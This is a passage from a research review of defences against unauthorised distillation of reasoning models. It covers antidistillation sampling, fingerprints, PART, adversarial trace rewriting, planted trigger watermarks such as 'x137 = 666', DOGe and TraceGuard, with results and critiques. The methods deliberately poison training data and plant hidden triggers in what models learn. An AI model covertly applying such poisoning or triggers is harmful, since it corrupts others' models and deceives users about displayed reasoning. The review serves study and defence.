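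Adding the penalty inside an exponential also has a theoretical justification. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) model a game in which the owner tries to minimize the value of its model's output to the student, while keeping that output within a limited KL divergence from normal. They prove that the owner's best response to a given student is to multiply each reply's normal probability by e^(−λ × value) and rescale. If "value" means the help a student gets from one small training step, then value is the inner product above with its sign reversed, and antidistillation sampling follows as an approximation.

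Antidistillation sampling is only an approximation because the proof covers whole replies, while the software picks one token at a time. The software does not account for whether a harmless token will lead the teacher into a passage that harms the student, or whether a slightly harmful one will lead it back to a clear explanation.

### Results on school mathematics

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training a Qwen model on traces from R1. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which belongs to a different family from the proxy, as a real distiller's model might.

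The tests used three benchmarks: GSM8K (word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (harder competition problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of each benchmark's training questions to compute g, using the teacher's traces on those questions as the good examples. They trained the student on traces for the other 70%, making four passes over them. For comparison, they tested an undistilled student with a few worked examples in its prompt so that it would use the right format.

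With no defence, the teacher answered 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and a student trained on its traces answered 65% correctly. Mild antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy to 89% and the student's to 56%. Savani and colleagues report that student accuracy also fell on MMLU and MATH, with relatively little loss of teacher accuracy.

Stronger settings did more harm to both teacher and student. In the talk *Antidistillation Sampling*, Kolter (2025), a co-author of the paper, reported that the student scored about 45% on GSM8K when the teacher scored 80%. When the teacher scored 70%, the traces didn't help the student at all.

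| Teacher's score on GSM8K | Student trained on antidistilled traces | Student trained on high-temperature traces |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no defence) | 65% | 65% |
| 89% | 56% | about 65% |
| 80% | about 45% | no figure |
| 70% | no better than undistilled | better than undistilled |
| 20% | no figure | worse than undistilled |

The last column shows the main baseline, raising the temperature. This also makes a teacher's traces worse once the teacher starts to ramble, so a better method has to harm the student more for the same loss of teacher accuracy. Antidistillation sampling clearly does, since temperature alone pushes the student below its undistilled level only when the teacher's own score falls to 20%.

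In a second baseline, Savani and colleagues shuffled the penalties at each position among the tokens and randomly flipped some of their signs. The shuffled penalties disturb the teacher about as much as the real ones but no longer indicate which tokens harm the proxy. At the same teacher accuracy, they harmed students less, so the real penalties' effect doesn't come simply from adding noise of the right size.

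The mild setting takes 9 points off the student's score and 1 point off the teacher's. In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues put the benefit of ordinary traces at about 30 points, so the student still keeps roughly two-thirds of it, and a distiller would probably still take the traces. The strong setting removes all of the benefit, but the teacher then gets three problems in ten wrong instead of one. Few paying customers would accept that, so an owner could use the strong setting only on accounts that it already suspects.

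The effect also depends on the task. In the slides' comparison of the three benchmarks, when the teacher lost 5 points, the student lost about 10 points on one, 20 on another and only 3 on the third. The slides label the smallest loss "Hard task, academic scale", and it is presumably the MATH result. A 3-billion-parameter student may learn so little from traces on competition problems that altering them can't reduce its score much. If so, a larger student might show a bigger effect, but the experiment doesn't test this. The question matters because distillers of frontier models mostly want help with hard problems.

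Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic trade-off in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, rerunning the GSM8K experiment at ETH Zurich with the same models and 5,231 training problems. While the teacher's accuracy stayed above 70%, a 20% drop in it came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Like the original researchers, they scored students by adding the words "Final Answer" after each reply and letting the model write 32 more tokens. This score does not measure whether the reasoning before the answer made sense.

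### The cost and the choice of proxy

For every token, the software runs the teacher once and the proxy twice. In the main experiments, the proxy was a little under half the size of the teacher, so the two extra runs nearly doubled the computation. Running time can increase by more than that. Allouah and colleagues report that the best existing defence took about 2.9 times as long as the teacher alone on GSM8K.

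The extra computation would matter less for a frontier model. Two runs of a 3-billion-parameter proxy add only about 2% to the computation of a teacher that uses 300 billion parameters per token. But if the student were a rival's flagship model, the company would be using a very small proxy to predict the behaviour of a very large student. The main experiments avoided this problem because the proxy and the student were the same size.

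Within that range, the choice of proxy mattered less than one might expect. Text sampled using a Qwen proxy also harmed a Llama student. Results were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the same family, whether Qwen or Llama. Savani and colleagues also tried a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy, half the usual size, with the same Llama student.

Changing the proxy probably means retuning the strength, λ, because it multiplies a penalty whose size depends on the proxy's gradients, which differ from model to model.

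Small changes in λ can sharply lower the teacher's score, even with a fixed proxy. In the example traces that Savani and colleagues published, the teacher scored 82% at λ = 0.00248, 70.8% at 0.00357 and 28.4% at 0.0065. With the same three models, Libon and colleagues could raise λ to 0.107 before the teacher fell to 70%, about 30 times the value that gave 70.8% in the published traces. A λ value from one piece of software is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another, and an owner would have to measure the damage to its own model after every change.

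The sampling rule adds the proxy's penalty for each token to the teacher's score for the same token, so the two models must have matching vocabularies. This requirement was easy to meet here because both models derive from Qwen. The student can use any vocabulary because it is trained only on text.

The poison also depends on the held-out task. In these experiments, the good traces used to compute g came from the same benchmark later used to test the student. A distiller may want a student that is good at coding, law and chemistry, and a penalty computed on school arithmetic might do little harm in those subjects. The owner can choose any loss, including one that covers many subjects, but a direction that hurts average performance may hurt each subject less.

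*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method relies on one proxy to stand in for every student a distiller might train. It also finds that the harm easily wears off when the distiller follows fine-tuning with RL. In 2025, Kolter called the method "not a practical approach yet by any means". He thought it more interesting as a demonstration that ordinary-looking samples can serve a second purpose when somebody trains on them.

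### Fingerprints from the same formula

That second purpose can be something other than harm, because the derivation works for any quantity that the owner can write as a smooth function of the proxy's weights. If ℓ measures a harmless but recognizable habit, the owner can use the same method to choose tokens that teach a student the habit. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* to show that a model has trained on a teacher's output. Several of them also worked on antidistillation sampling.

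Such evidence would be useful in the current disputes, where Anthropic has relied mainly on network and account records. A fingerprint would be in the suspect model itself, and anyone with the key could test for it.

The habit comes from an earlier watermarking scheme. Before each token, a hash of the owner's secret key and the last two tokens determines which half of the vocabulary is green and which half is red. The lists look random to anyone without the key, and they change with every pair of tokens. The original watermark adds the same bonus to the score of every green token, so marked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Earlier research had found that a student trained on such text develops a weaker preference for green tokens.

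Xu and colleagues wanted the student to absorb more of it for the same loss of quality. They took L, the probability that the proxy's next token is green, as the quantity to increase. But the green list changes at every position, so the direction g changes too, and the defender can no longer prepare two altered copies in advance. They got around this by assuming that all directions in the proxy's scores matter about equally. The inner product then reduces to

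Δ(v) = p(v) × (1 − L) if v is green, and −p(v) × L if v is red

where p(v) is the proxy's probability for v. This takes one run of the proxy per token, where antidistillation sampling takes two.

Suppose the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the first and last are green. Then L is 0.7, and the scores are 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. The original watermark would give both green tokens the same bonus. The new rule gives the likely one a bonus six times as large, so it seldom causes an odd word to be chosen. When the proxy gives one token nearly all the probability, all the scores are close to zero. That should protect the digits in a calculation, where a wrong choice ruins the answer.

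To test a suspect model, the owner gives it many passages and checks how often its next token is green. If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can read off the probabilities. Otherwise it asks for one token per passage and counts. A model that has never seen the fingerprint should choose green about half the time. If the observed share over n passages is s, the chance of an innocent model scoring that high is at most

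exp(−2n(s − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 passages, a green share of 51% gives a bound of about 0.14, which is very weak evidence. A share of 52% gives about 0.0003. Even a very small bias toward green can therefore become strong evidence if the owner asks enough questions.

Xu and colleagues tested school mathematics, conversation and short programs. On GSM8K, at the same teacher accuracy, the older watermark gave a typical bound of 0.09 and the new fingerprint gave 0.01. They also ran 100 trials with fingerprinted students and 100 with students without fingerprints. In the most realistic version, the student differed from the proxy, and the owner had access to neither its probabilities nor its training data. With the threshold set to flag none of the students without fingerprints, the new method detected 55% of the fingerprinted students and the older one detected 24%.

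At the fingerprint strength that produced those rates, the teacher solved only about two-thirds of the problems, compared with the 90% that Savani and colleagues measured for the same model without a defence. Weaker fingerprints reduce accuracy less but are harder to detect. But when the proxy and the student were the same model, even a strong fingerprint barely reduced what the student learned, so a distiller would have little reason to suspect the data.

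A positive test shows that the suspect model trained on marked text, but not how its developer got the text. Customers post chatbot replies online, and another company may collect them along with the rest of the web. The owner could reduce this ambiguity by marking only the replies it sends to suspicious accounts, which would also spare ordinary customers the loss of quality. Xu and colleagues expect owners to do this. A distiller would then probably collect a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and in their experiments the fingerprint weakened as the marked share fell, until neither method could detect it reliably.

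## Rewriting a finished trace before the user sees it

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy. A model's owner can avoid this by letting the model finish its reasoning as usual and altering only the displayed copy. But users then see a substitute for the real reasoning, which may be dishonest.

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft Research built PART, a system that rewrites finished traces, which they describe in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). They wanted to keep everything in a trace that a human reader would value, and accepted a moderate effect on student models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis looked for the largest effect they could get while keeping the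 answer correct and the text coherent.

### Self-talk as training data

Traces are full of remarks such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see", which Ding and colleagues call self-talk. Fine-tuning adjusts a student model most on tokens to which it assigned low probability, so they argue that self-talk matters far more for training the student than for a reader.

Ding and colleagues found that a student gave many of its lowest probabilities on a teacher's traces to self-talk. The probabilities of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed below average throughout training. Removing self-talk should therefore disturb training a good deal, while the reader would lose almost nothing.

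The claim that self-talk carries little reasoning may be wrong. "Wait" often comes just before a model rereads the question or checks a result, so a student that learns when to write "Wait" may also be learning when to check. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model used human-sounding remarks and logical connectors much as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, did, but this doesn't prove that the remarks help. A token that stays hard to predict may be partly noise, in which case its large gradient would teach the student little.

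### Conclusions before working

PART's first step turns self-talk into plain statements and removes the first person. Its second step moves a few important intermediate conclusions in each passage ahead of the working that supports them. Mathematicians often state a lemma before its proof, and their readers cope well with that order. The order is harder for a student model, because it has to write the conclusion before it has done the working.

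These three traces for the ticket problem illustrate the difference. Neither paper contains them, but the last follows the instruction that worked best for Ma, Yeoh and colleagues.

- **Original:** Okay, twelve people at £14 each. Let me get the full price first: 12 × 14 = 168. Hmm, is there a discount? Twelve is more than ten, so yes, 25% off. A quarter of 168 is 42, and 168 − 42 = 126. Wait, let me check that. £10.50 × 12 = 126. Good.
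- **PART:** The group pays £126. The full price is 12 × 14 = 168. The discount of 25% applies, since twelve is more than ten. A quarter of 168 is 42, and 168 − 42 = 126. A check gives the same total: £10.50 × 12 = 126.
- **Technical rewrite:** The cardinality of the party exceeds the decadal threshold, thereby activating the quartile abatement. The unabated aggregate of 168, diminished by 42, yields a terminal liability of 126.

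A student model trained on the PART version learns to state the total first. On a new question, it therefore has to produce a total before calculating it, and the working that follows may not agree with that total.

Ding and colleagues first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite traces, then trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on pairs of original and rewritten passages. With a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1, the small model adds less than 1% to the parameters and about 4% to the computation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, object that rewriting a finished trace slows down the reply. PART rewrites a trace in segments, so an owner could perhaps release the early ones while the teacher is still generating the rest, but a conclusion could then move only within its own segment.

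### Does the reader lose anything?

Ding and colleagues tested whether PART keeps the information in a trace, using short summaries for comparison. They searched the rewritten trace for close matches to the original wording and found them for 91% of the text, compared with 18% for summaries. They also used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. By this measure, the text nearest to an original trace was its PART version 90.1% of the time and its summary 7.3% of the time.

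Reusing the original's words raises the score on both measures, and PART reuses most of them. A trace with its sentences shuffled would also score well on the first measure. The embedding scores differ little between a full trace and a short one. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for summaries, where 1 means identical.

For the third check, Ding and colleagues collected 31 questionnaires from people, each with two comparisons between an original trace and its PART version and two between a PART version and a summary. Most people found the PART versions about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than the summaries. But the questionnaire measured only how informative the traces seemed, not whether readers could still find mistakes in the reasoning, which is one of the main reasons to read a trace.

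### PART's effect by student, task and data

Ding and colleagues measured the harm by training Qwen models of several sizes on either original or rewritten traces, then testing them on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions. The table shows the average score over four benchmarks and the score on one of them, AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics exam.

| Student | Training traces | Average, original | Average, PART | AIME, original | AIME, PART |
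|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 22.1 |
| 14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| 7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

Every student did worse in every subject. The losses didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Among the students trained on 17,000 traces, the 14-billion-parameter one lost the most on average and the largest one lost the least. The 32-billion-parameter student solved about two fewer of the 30 AIME problems, and its programming score fell from 71.0 to 62.4.

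More data did little to make up for the rewriting. Increasing the training set from 17,000 to 114,000 examples raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average by just over one point with PART traces, compared with six points with original traces. This comparison is rough because the two collections contain different problems. But Ding and colleagues also trained on samples of different sizes from the larger collection, and again students learned less from many rewritten traces than from a smaller number of originals.

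A larger student makes up for the harm more easily. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on PART traces still beat the 14-billion-parameter model trained on originals, 63.7 to 60.8. Ding and colleagues don't report how the students scored before any distillation, so readers can't calculate from their table what share of the benefit a distiller keeps. They also tested the two steps only together, so the scores would look the same even if nearly all the harm came from the new order and the argument about self-talk were wrong.

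The rewriting is also detectable. Self-talk words such as "Hmm" made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the rewritten ones, and a classifier that only counts such words caught 88.3% of the rewritten traces while wrongly flagging 1% of originals. Ding and colleagues see this as a way to recognize a model that trained on PART text. It is weak evidence, because a developer may prefer a model that uses few such words. A distiller can also count them to find out that someone has edited the data.

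### Searching for a harmful instruction

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher that Savani and colleagues used for antidistillation sampling. An assistant model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the teacher's finished traces. The simplest instruction was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct final answer.

The researchers then automated the search for a better instruction. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, proposed new instructions based on earlier ones and their scores. To score an instruction, the researchers had the assistant rewrite traces for 100 school mathematics problems, fine-tuned three small proxy students on the rewritten traces, and measured how much worse they did on 100 other problems than students trained on the originals. After five rounds with about six candidates each, the highest-scoring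 instruction told the assistant to restate the reasoning in an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" and make it less clear to non-specialists. The instruction did not mention the answer.

### Shifting embeddings

Their other approach resembles antidistillation sampling but works on text that already exists. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, its embedding, and small changes to that list have a calculable effect on training. Let E stand for the embeddings of a whole trace, θ(E) for the proxy's weights after one training step on it, and ℓ for the held-out loss, which the owner again wants to raise. The software repeats the update

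E ← clip[E + α · sign(∇ ℓ(θ(E)))]

ten times, with α = 0.08. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and the clipping stops any number from moving more than 0.25 from where it began. Finally, the software replaces each shifted embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real token. It leaves the tokens of the final answer alone.

The gradient here is expensive, because it has to track how the training step itself changes as the trace changes. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues also tried a shortcut that raises the proxy's loss on the trace itself and ignores the held-out examples. Another variant keeps the full calculation but adds random noise to the proxy's weights, so that the edits depend less on one exact model. These are the accuracy figures on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

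| Training text | Teacher | Llama 1B student | Llama 3B student | Qwen 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 88.8% | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Simple instruction | 91.2% | 9.6% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Optimized instruction | 91.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Embeddings, shortcut | 88.8% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| Embeddings, full calculation | 88.8% | 19.9% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Embeddings, with noise | 88.8% | 15.0% | 41.4% | 55.0% |
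| Final answers only | – | 4.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

The instructions did far more damage than the embedding method. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues don't settle why, but their results suggest some reasons. The embedding method changed only a little over 100 tokens per trace on average, because many small shifts round back to the original token, while an assistant can replace every sentence. That freedom probably matters most, since even the simple, unoptimized instruction beat every embedding variant on GSM8K. Overfitting to the proxy probably matters too. Adding noise to the proxy's weights made the edits more harmful to other students, and the crude shortcut beat the full calculation by more than seven points on two of the three students. The optimized instruction also benefited from being scored on students that had finished training, while the embedding method accounts for only one training step.

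On the harder MATH benchmark, the optimized instruction cut the Qwen student's score from 44.2% to 13.7%. The simple instruction cut it almost as far, to 15.2%, so most of the drop came from the assistant rather than the search.

### Where the teacher's extra accuracy comes from

The teacher's score on MATH rose from 64.8% to 87.1% because the assistant, a model about 17 times its size, corrected the teacher's mistakes. The owner of a frontier model has no stronger model to do this. When Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the teacher's GSM8K score fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and the Llama 3B student's score fell to 30.2%, compared with 8.6% with the larger assistant. With 120-billion-parameter models as both teacher and assistant, the teacher's score stayed at about 93% and the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. Rewriting therefore still lowers students' scores when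 the assistant has no size advantage, but by less.

An assistant that rewrites the trace can make a correct answer wrong as well as fix a wrong one. To guarantee that the user gets the teacher's answer unchanged, an owner would have to remove the answer before rewriting the trace and reattach it afterwards.

Some of the reported harm is weaker evidence than it appears. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 95.3% on GSM8K before any distillation and 43.9% after training on the technical rewrites. But the teacher scored only 88.8%, so a distiller would have had no reason to use it for that student. The experiment also lacks a comparison student trained on the original traces, and those might have lowered the score too.

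### Is the technical version still the same trace?

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, grade 150 rewritten MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The originals averaged 4.01, the optimized rewrites 3.83, the simple rewrites 3.09 and traces from antidistillation sampling 2.71. The researchers also measured perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from at each step. It rose from 2.33 for the originals to 3.79 for the optimized rewrites, so the text had become less predictable but not nonsensical.

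Neither check compares a rewrite with its original, so a fluent text that skipped half the arithmetic could score well on both. The grader is also a poor stand-in for customers, because a language model can easily follow esoteric vocabulary, while the instruction was meant to confuse non-specialists. PART's tests at least checked for the original content, and some of them involved people.

A further experiment makes the missing comparison more important. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in esoteric technical language from the start, without an assistant model to rewrite its traces. Students trained on these traces scored within about three points of students trained on normal ones. The researchers conclude that the teacher has to produce good reasoning before the trace is damaged. But the small teacher may have mostly failed to follow the instruction. Or odd vocabulary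 may be harmless and the assistant may hurt students by dropping steps, in which case the rewrite would work much as a summary does.

### A watermark in the same rewrite

The assistant can also plant a watermark. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues gave it a different instruction, to keep the logical steps and hide a fixed statement such as "x137 = 666" somewhere in the text, and applied this to 10% of the traces. To test a suspect model, the owner prompts it with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers 666. The student should otherwise learn normally, and it scored within 1.2 points of one trained on clean traces. The watermark therefore helps an owner detect distillation but doesn't stop the distiller from getting a good student.

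In 100 trials for each student, five questions were enough to identify a marked Llama 8B student every time and a marked Qwen 1.5B student 98% of the time. The Llama 3B student was harder to identify, at 55% with five questions and 99% with 20. The false alarm rate was zero for all three students with five questions. With 20, it was 2% for the Llama 8B student and zero for the other two. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues describe this as essentially no false alarms. A hundred trials can't support much more precision than that, because a test with a true false alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in 20. An owner planning a public accusation would want more trials and several unrelated statements.

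The antidistillation fingerprints of Xu and colleagues rely on a slight statistical preference that may take thousands of passages to detect, so a test that needs only a handful of questions is much more practical. But the mark it detects is a visible piece of text. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues assume that the distiller doesn't know the statement, and they tested a crude way of removing it, deleting the three tokens on each side of every equals sign. The mark survived, and the students lost 44 to 57 points because the deletion also removed arithmetic from their training data. A distiller could more simply count repeated phrases. An equation about x137 that appears in a tenth of all traces, whatever the problem, would stand out, so an owner would need many different statements, each used rarely.

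### Same meaning, different lesson

Both papers rely on the idea that a text can keep its meaning for a reader and still teach a model less. The order of sentences is the clearest case. Write q for the question, w for the working and c for the conclusion. By the rules of probability,

p(w | q) × p(c | q, w) = p(c | q) × p(w | q, c)

A trace contains the same information whether the working w or the conclusion c comes first, and a student model with unlimited computation could learn equally well from either order. A real student finds it easy to predict the conclusion from the question and the working, p(c | q, w), but hard to predict it from the question alone, p(c | q), for the same reason that it struggles to get from a summary to an answer. A person reading the finished trace doesn't have this problem because they can look ahead to the working.

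The effect of vocabulary is harder to explain. Students get worse when PART removes tokens they find surprising, but they get much worse when the technical rewrite makes the text more surprising. The size of the gradient can't explain both results, so its direction must matter too. A large gradient toward predicting "quartile abatement" teaches the student a term when it could have learned when to take a quarter. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite Lippmann and Yang's earlier finding that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style. If so, a model's owner can make distillation less effective by degrading only the style of the trace.

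Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, concludes by contrast that rewording which preserves meaning also preserves most of what a student can learn. He had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase a teacher's answers at three strengths, the strongest of which let it reorganize them freely as long as the content stayed correct. Students trained on the results scored 66.0%, 63.4% and 69.4% on competition mathematics, against 67.8% without paraphrasing. When he removed the reasoning and left only the final answers, the score fell to 31.4%. He tested a single pair of models from the same family, and the teacher had its reasoning mode switched off, so its answers probably contained little self-talk to remove.

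These results are compatible if rewording alone does little harm and the damage comes from particular changes, such as putting conclusions first or leaving out steps. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses similar reasoning to target the few sentences that the rest of a trace most depends on. A researcher could find out which changes matter by reordering some traces in a set, putting others into technical language with every calculation intact, and cutting steps from the rest.

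### Paraphrasing it back

If the information is still in the rewritten trace, a distiller should be able to put it back into a useful form. Ding and colleagues report no test of this. PART seems easy to reverse, since a model could move each conclusion back to after its working and add a "Wait" before each check. Keeping more of the information makes this reversal harder to prevent.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues ran their technical rewrites through Parrot, a small paraphrasing program, before training the students. The students got worse, with the Qwen model falling from 13.6% to 6.4% on GSM8K. A training method that gives more weight to the key steps of each trace didn't help either, and left the same student at 7.7%. Allouah and colleagues point out that nobody had tested trace rewriting against a distiller who gives more weight to the traces a student learns most from.

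The Parrot result is weak evidence about the rewrites, because Parrot also damages good traces. In the watermark experiment, the traces were sound and students learned normally from them, but students trained on Parrot's paraphrases scored 27 to 37 points lower. A distiller with a better paraphraser would avoid this damage.

In November 2026, Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested whether rewriting could repair traces altered by their own defence, which changes a model's internal activity so that it reasons in one of four awkward styles. The instruction for one style, "Jargon", closely resembles the one that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues arrived at. An older paraphraser, DIPPER, failed to repair the traces. Ngo and Chattopadhyay then asked an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite them like a careful tutor, keeping every fact and number and dropping irrelevant remarks. Student models learned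 easily from the result, and the jargon traces were among those that became more useful after the cleaning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not try this on the traces of Ma, Yeoh and colleagues. If those traces have lost steps, the cleaner would have to work the steps out again, which a 14-billion-parameter model can do for school mathematics.

A distiller therefore has to process the data one more time. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Cleaning a set of traces with a 14-billion-parameter model would then take about a tenth of the computation needed to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter student on them three times.

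## Making poisoned traces fluent and hard to detect

A distiller will only spend computation on cleaning traces if it notices something wrong with them. Antidistillation sampling at strong settings makes the problem obvious to distillers and ordinary readers, because it fills traces with repeated words, broken fragments and scraps of other languages. Several later methods therefore try to harm student models with traces that still read like normal reasoning.

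### How garbled the traces get

*Hiding in Plain Sight* counts the degenerate traces a teacher model produced on 2,470 competition problems from MATH. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used in most of this research, limited to 2,048 tokens per reply. The researchers called a trace degenerate if one token appeared at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats.

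| | Normal traces | Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate traces | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Tokens that only repeat earlier ones | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Longest run of a single token, on average | 1.7 | 281.6 |
| Traces cut off at the length limit | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| Correct answers | 56.0% | 36.3% |

The teacher loses 20 points at this strong setting, but milder settings can also produce junk, as examples in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* show. In one example, the teacher correctly adds up the thickness of four books but writes "pistötik" or something similar after nearly every line. It then repeats the calculation and ends with about 23 lines of the same nonsense. At that setting, it still scores 84% on school mathematics. At a stronger setting, the teacher correctly works out a $15 bill, then writes some 900 repetitions of Chinese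 characters.

Both replies count as correct because the scoring software prompts the teacher for a final answer no matter how incoherent its trace has become. A customer would have to scroll through the nonsense.

The same paper's timing test suggests how much extra text this involves. A batch of 64 replies took 25.8 seconds with the teacher alone and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling, while output speed fell from 829 tokens per second to 465. Multiplying time by speed gives about 21,400 tokens for the first batch and 41,500 for the second. The proxy therefore accounts for only about half of the slowdown, and the rest comes from generating nearly twice as much text.

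A distiller can find the worst traces with an ordinary compression program, because repetitive text compresses well. The antidistilled traces shrank to 22% of their original size and normal ones to 38%.

### DOGe retrains the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, moved the alteration from sampling into training. The name is short for Defensive Output Generation. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software converts these scores into probabilities. DOGe retrains this layer and leaves the rest of the model alone. In effect, training minimizes

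error on sample solutions − λ × KL(teacher, proxy student)

where the second term covers the tokens of the reasoning but not those of the final answer. (The published formula has a plus sign, but the text makes clear that training should increase the divergence.) This is close to the nasty teacher's formula, with a proxy student in place of the ordinary teacher. After 100 training steps, the teacher favours wordings that the proxy would not expect.

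Unexpected wording isn't necessarily harmful, since it could convey an insight that the student lacks. Antidistillation sampling at least estimates how each token would affect the student's performance on a task. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that DOGe makes students worse, but they assume that text far from the proxy's predictions is also hard for other students to learn from, which is most of what they set out to prove.

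The case for DOGe therefore depends on its experiments. The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy after defensive training on GSM8K with the DeepSeek teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy. ARC tests school science and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
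| Gemma 1B student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The harm extended to subjects outside the defensive training and to students from different model families than the proxy. With a second teacher, Qwen3-8B, the Llama student lost 8 to 18 points and the Gemma student lost 15 to 23. Adding a second proxy changed the results by less than one point.

The baseline for the students' losses is less clear. In the description of the metrics, it is a student distilled from the unaltered teacher, but in the caption of the main results, it is a student that had no distillation. A loss of 12.9 points might only cancel the benefit of distillation in the first case, but in the second it would mean the distiller ended up with a worse model than it started with.

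Li and colleagues attribute the teacher's small gains in mathematics to adversarial training making its reasoning more robust, but the teacher was also practising mathematics problems during those 100 steps. Comparing it with a teacher trained with λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

DOGe requires no extra computation to generate a reply, and a provider could keep both the original and altered versions of the last layer and switch between them. But the strength of the protection, controlled by λ, is hard to set, and each change requires retraining. The protection was modest at λ = 0.00001 and strong at 0.00003, but at 0.0001 the performance of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero.

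*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* reports a less successful attempt to reproduce DOGe. In some runs, teacher accuracy collapsed to about 31%. In the usable runs, apparently tested on GSM8K, teachers scored 83 to 87% and their students scored 55 to 57%, compared with 57 to 60% for students of an undefended teacher. The student was a larger Llama model than the one in the table, which may explain part of the difference.

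Li and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each trace sounded natural. It judged 22% unnatural on GSM8K, 31% on MATH, 19% on ARC and 28% on CommonsenseQA. The model was told to count wordiness and needless self-checking as unnatural, but ordinary reasoning models do plenty of both, so these rates mean little without the rate for unaltered traces. The rates also don't match the sample size. The test used 30 traces per benchmark, so each rate should be a multiple of about 3.3%, but none of them is.

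Li and colleagues present one trace as an example of a rare failure. It mixes languages, much like traces from antidistillation sampling. Their successful traces are typically coherent but full of doubt and redundant checks. A reader could follow them, but reading them would take longer and might make a correct answer seem doubtful.

### Deleting a few influential sentences

*Hiding in Plain Sight* builds the risk of detection into the problem. It treats antidistillation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The owner moves first by choosing how to alter its traces, and the distiller then trains the best student it can. The owner's goal is

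max (over permitted alterations) of min (over student designs) of the student's error

Taking the minimum means the poison has to harm even the kind of student it affects least. The "permitted" alterations are those that stay close enough to normal text to pass a distiller's detection test. The test labels any set of traces as normal or altered, and an alteration is undetectable by that test if the altered set gets the same label as the normal one.

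Nobody can solve this game exactly for real language models, but a simple case suggests a strategy. Suppose the owner adds random noise to the teacher's token scores at k positions in a trace, with average squared size σ² at each one. The expected KL divergence between altered and normal output is then at most

k × σ² / 2

This ceiling is a hundred times lower for a method that alters 10 positions than for one that alters 1,000. But in practice, adding noise to single tokens worked badly. Strong noise put words such as "bullets" in the middle of unrelated sentences, and weak noise usually left the chosen token unchanged.

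The researchers turned to whole sentences, drawing on a finding by Bogdan and colleagues that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of a trace. Many of these "thought anchors" make a plan or express doubt, while sentences that carry out a calculation usually matter less. Finding the anchors properly requires a detailed analysis of the model's internal activity, so the first version of the method, TraceGuard, instead deletes up to k sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm".

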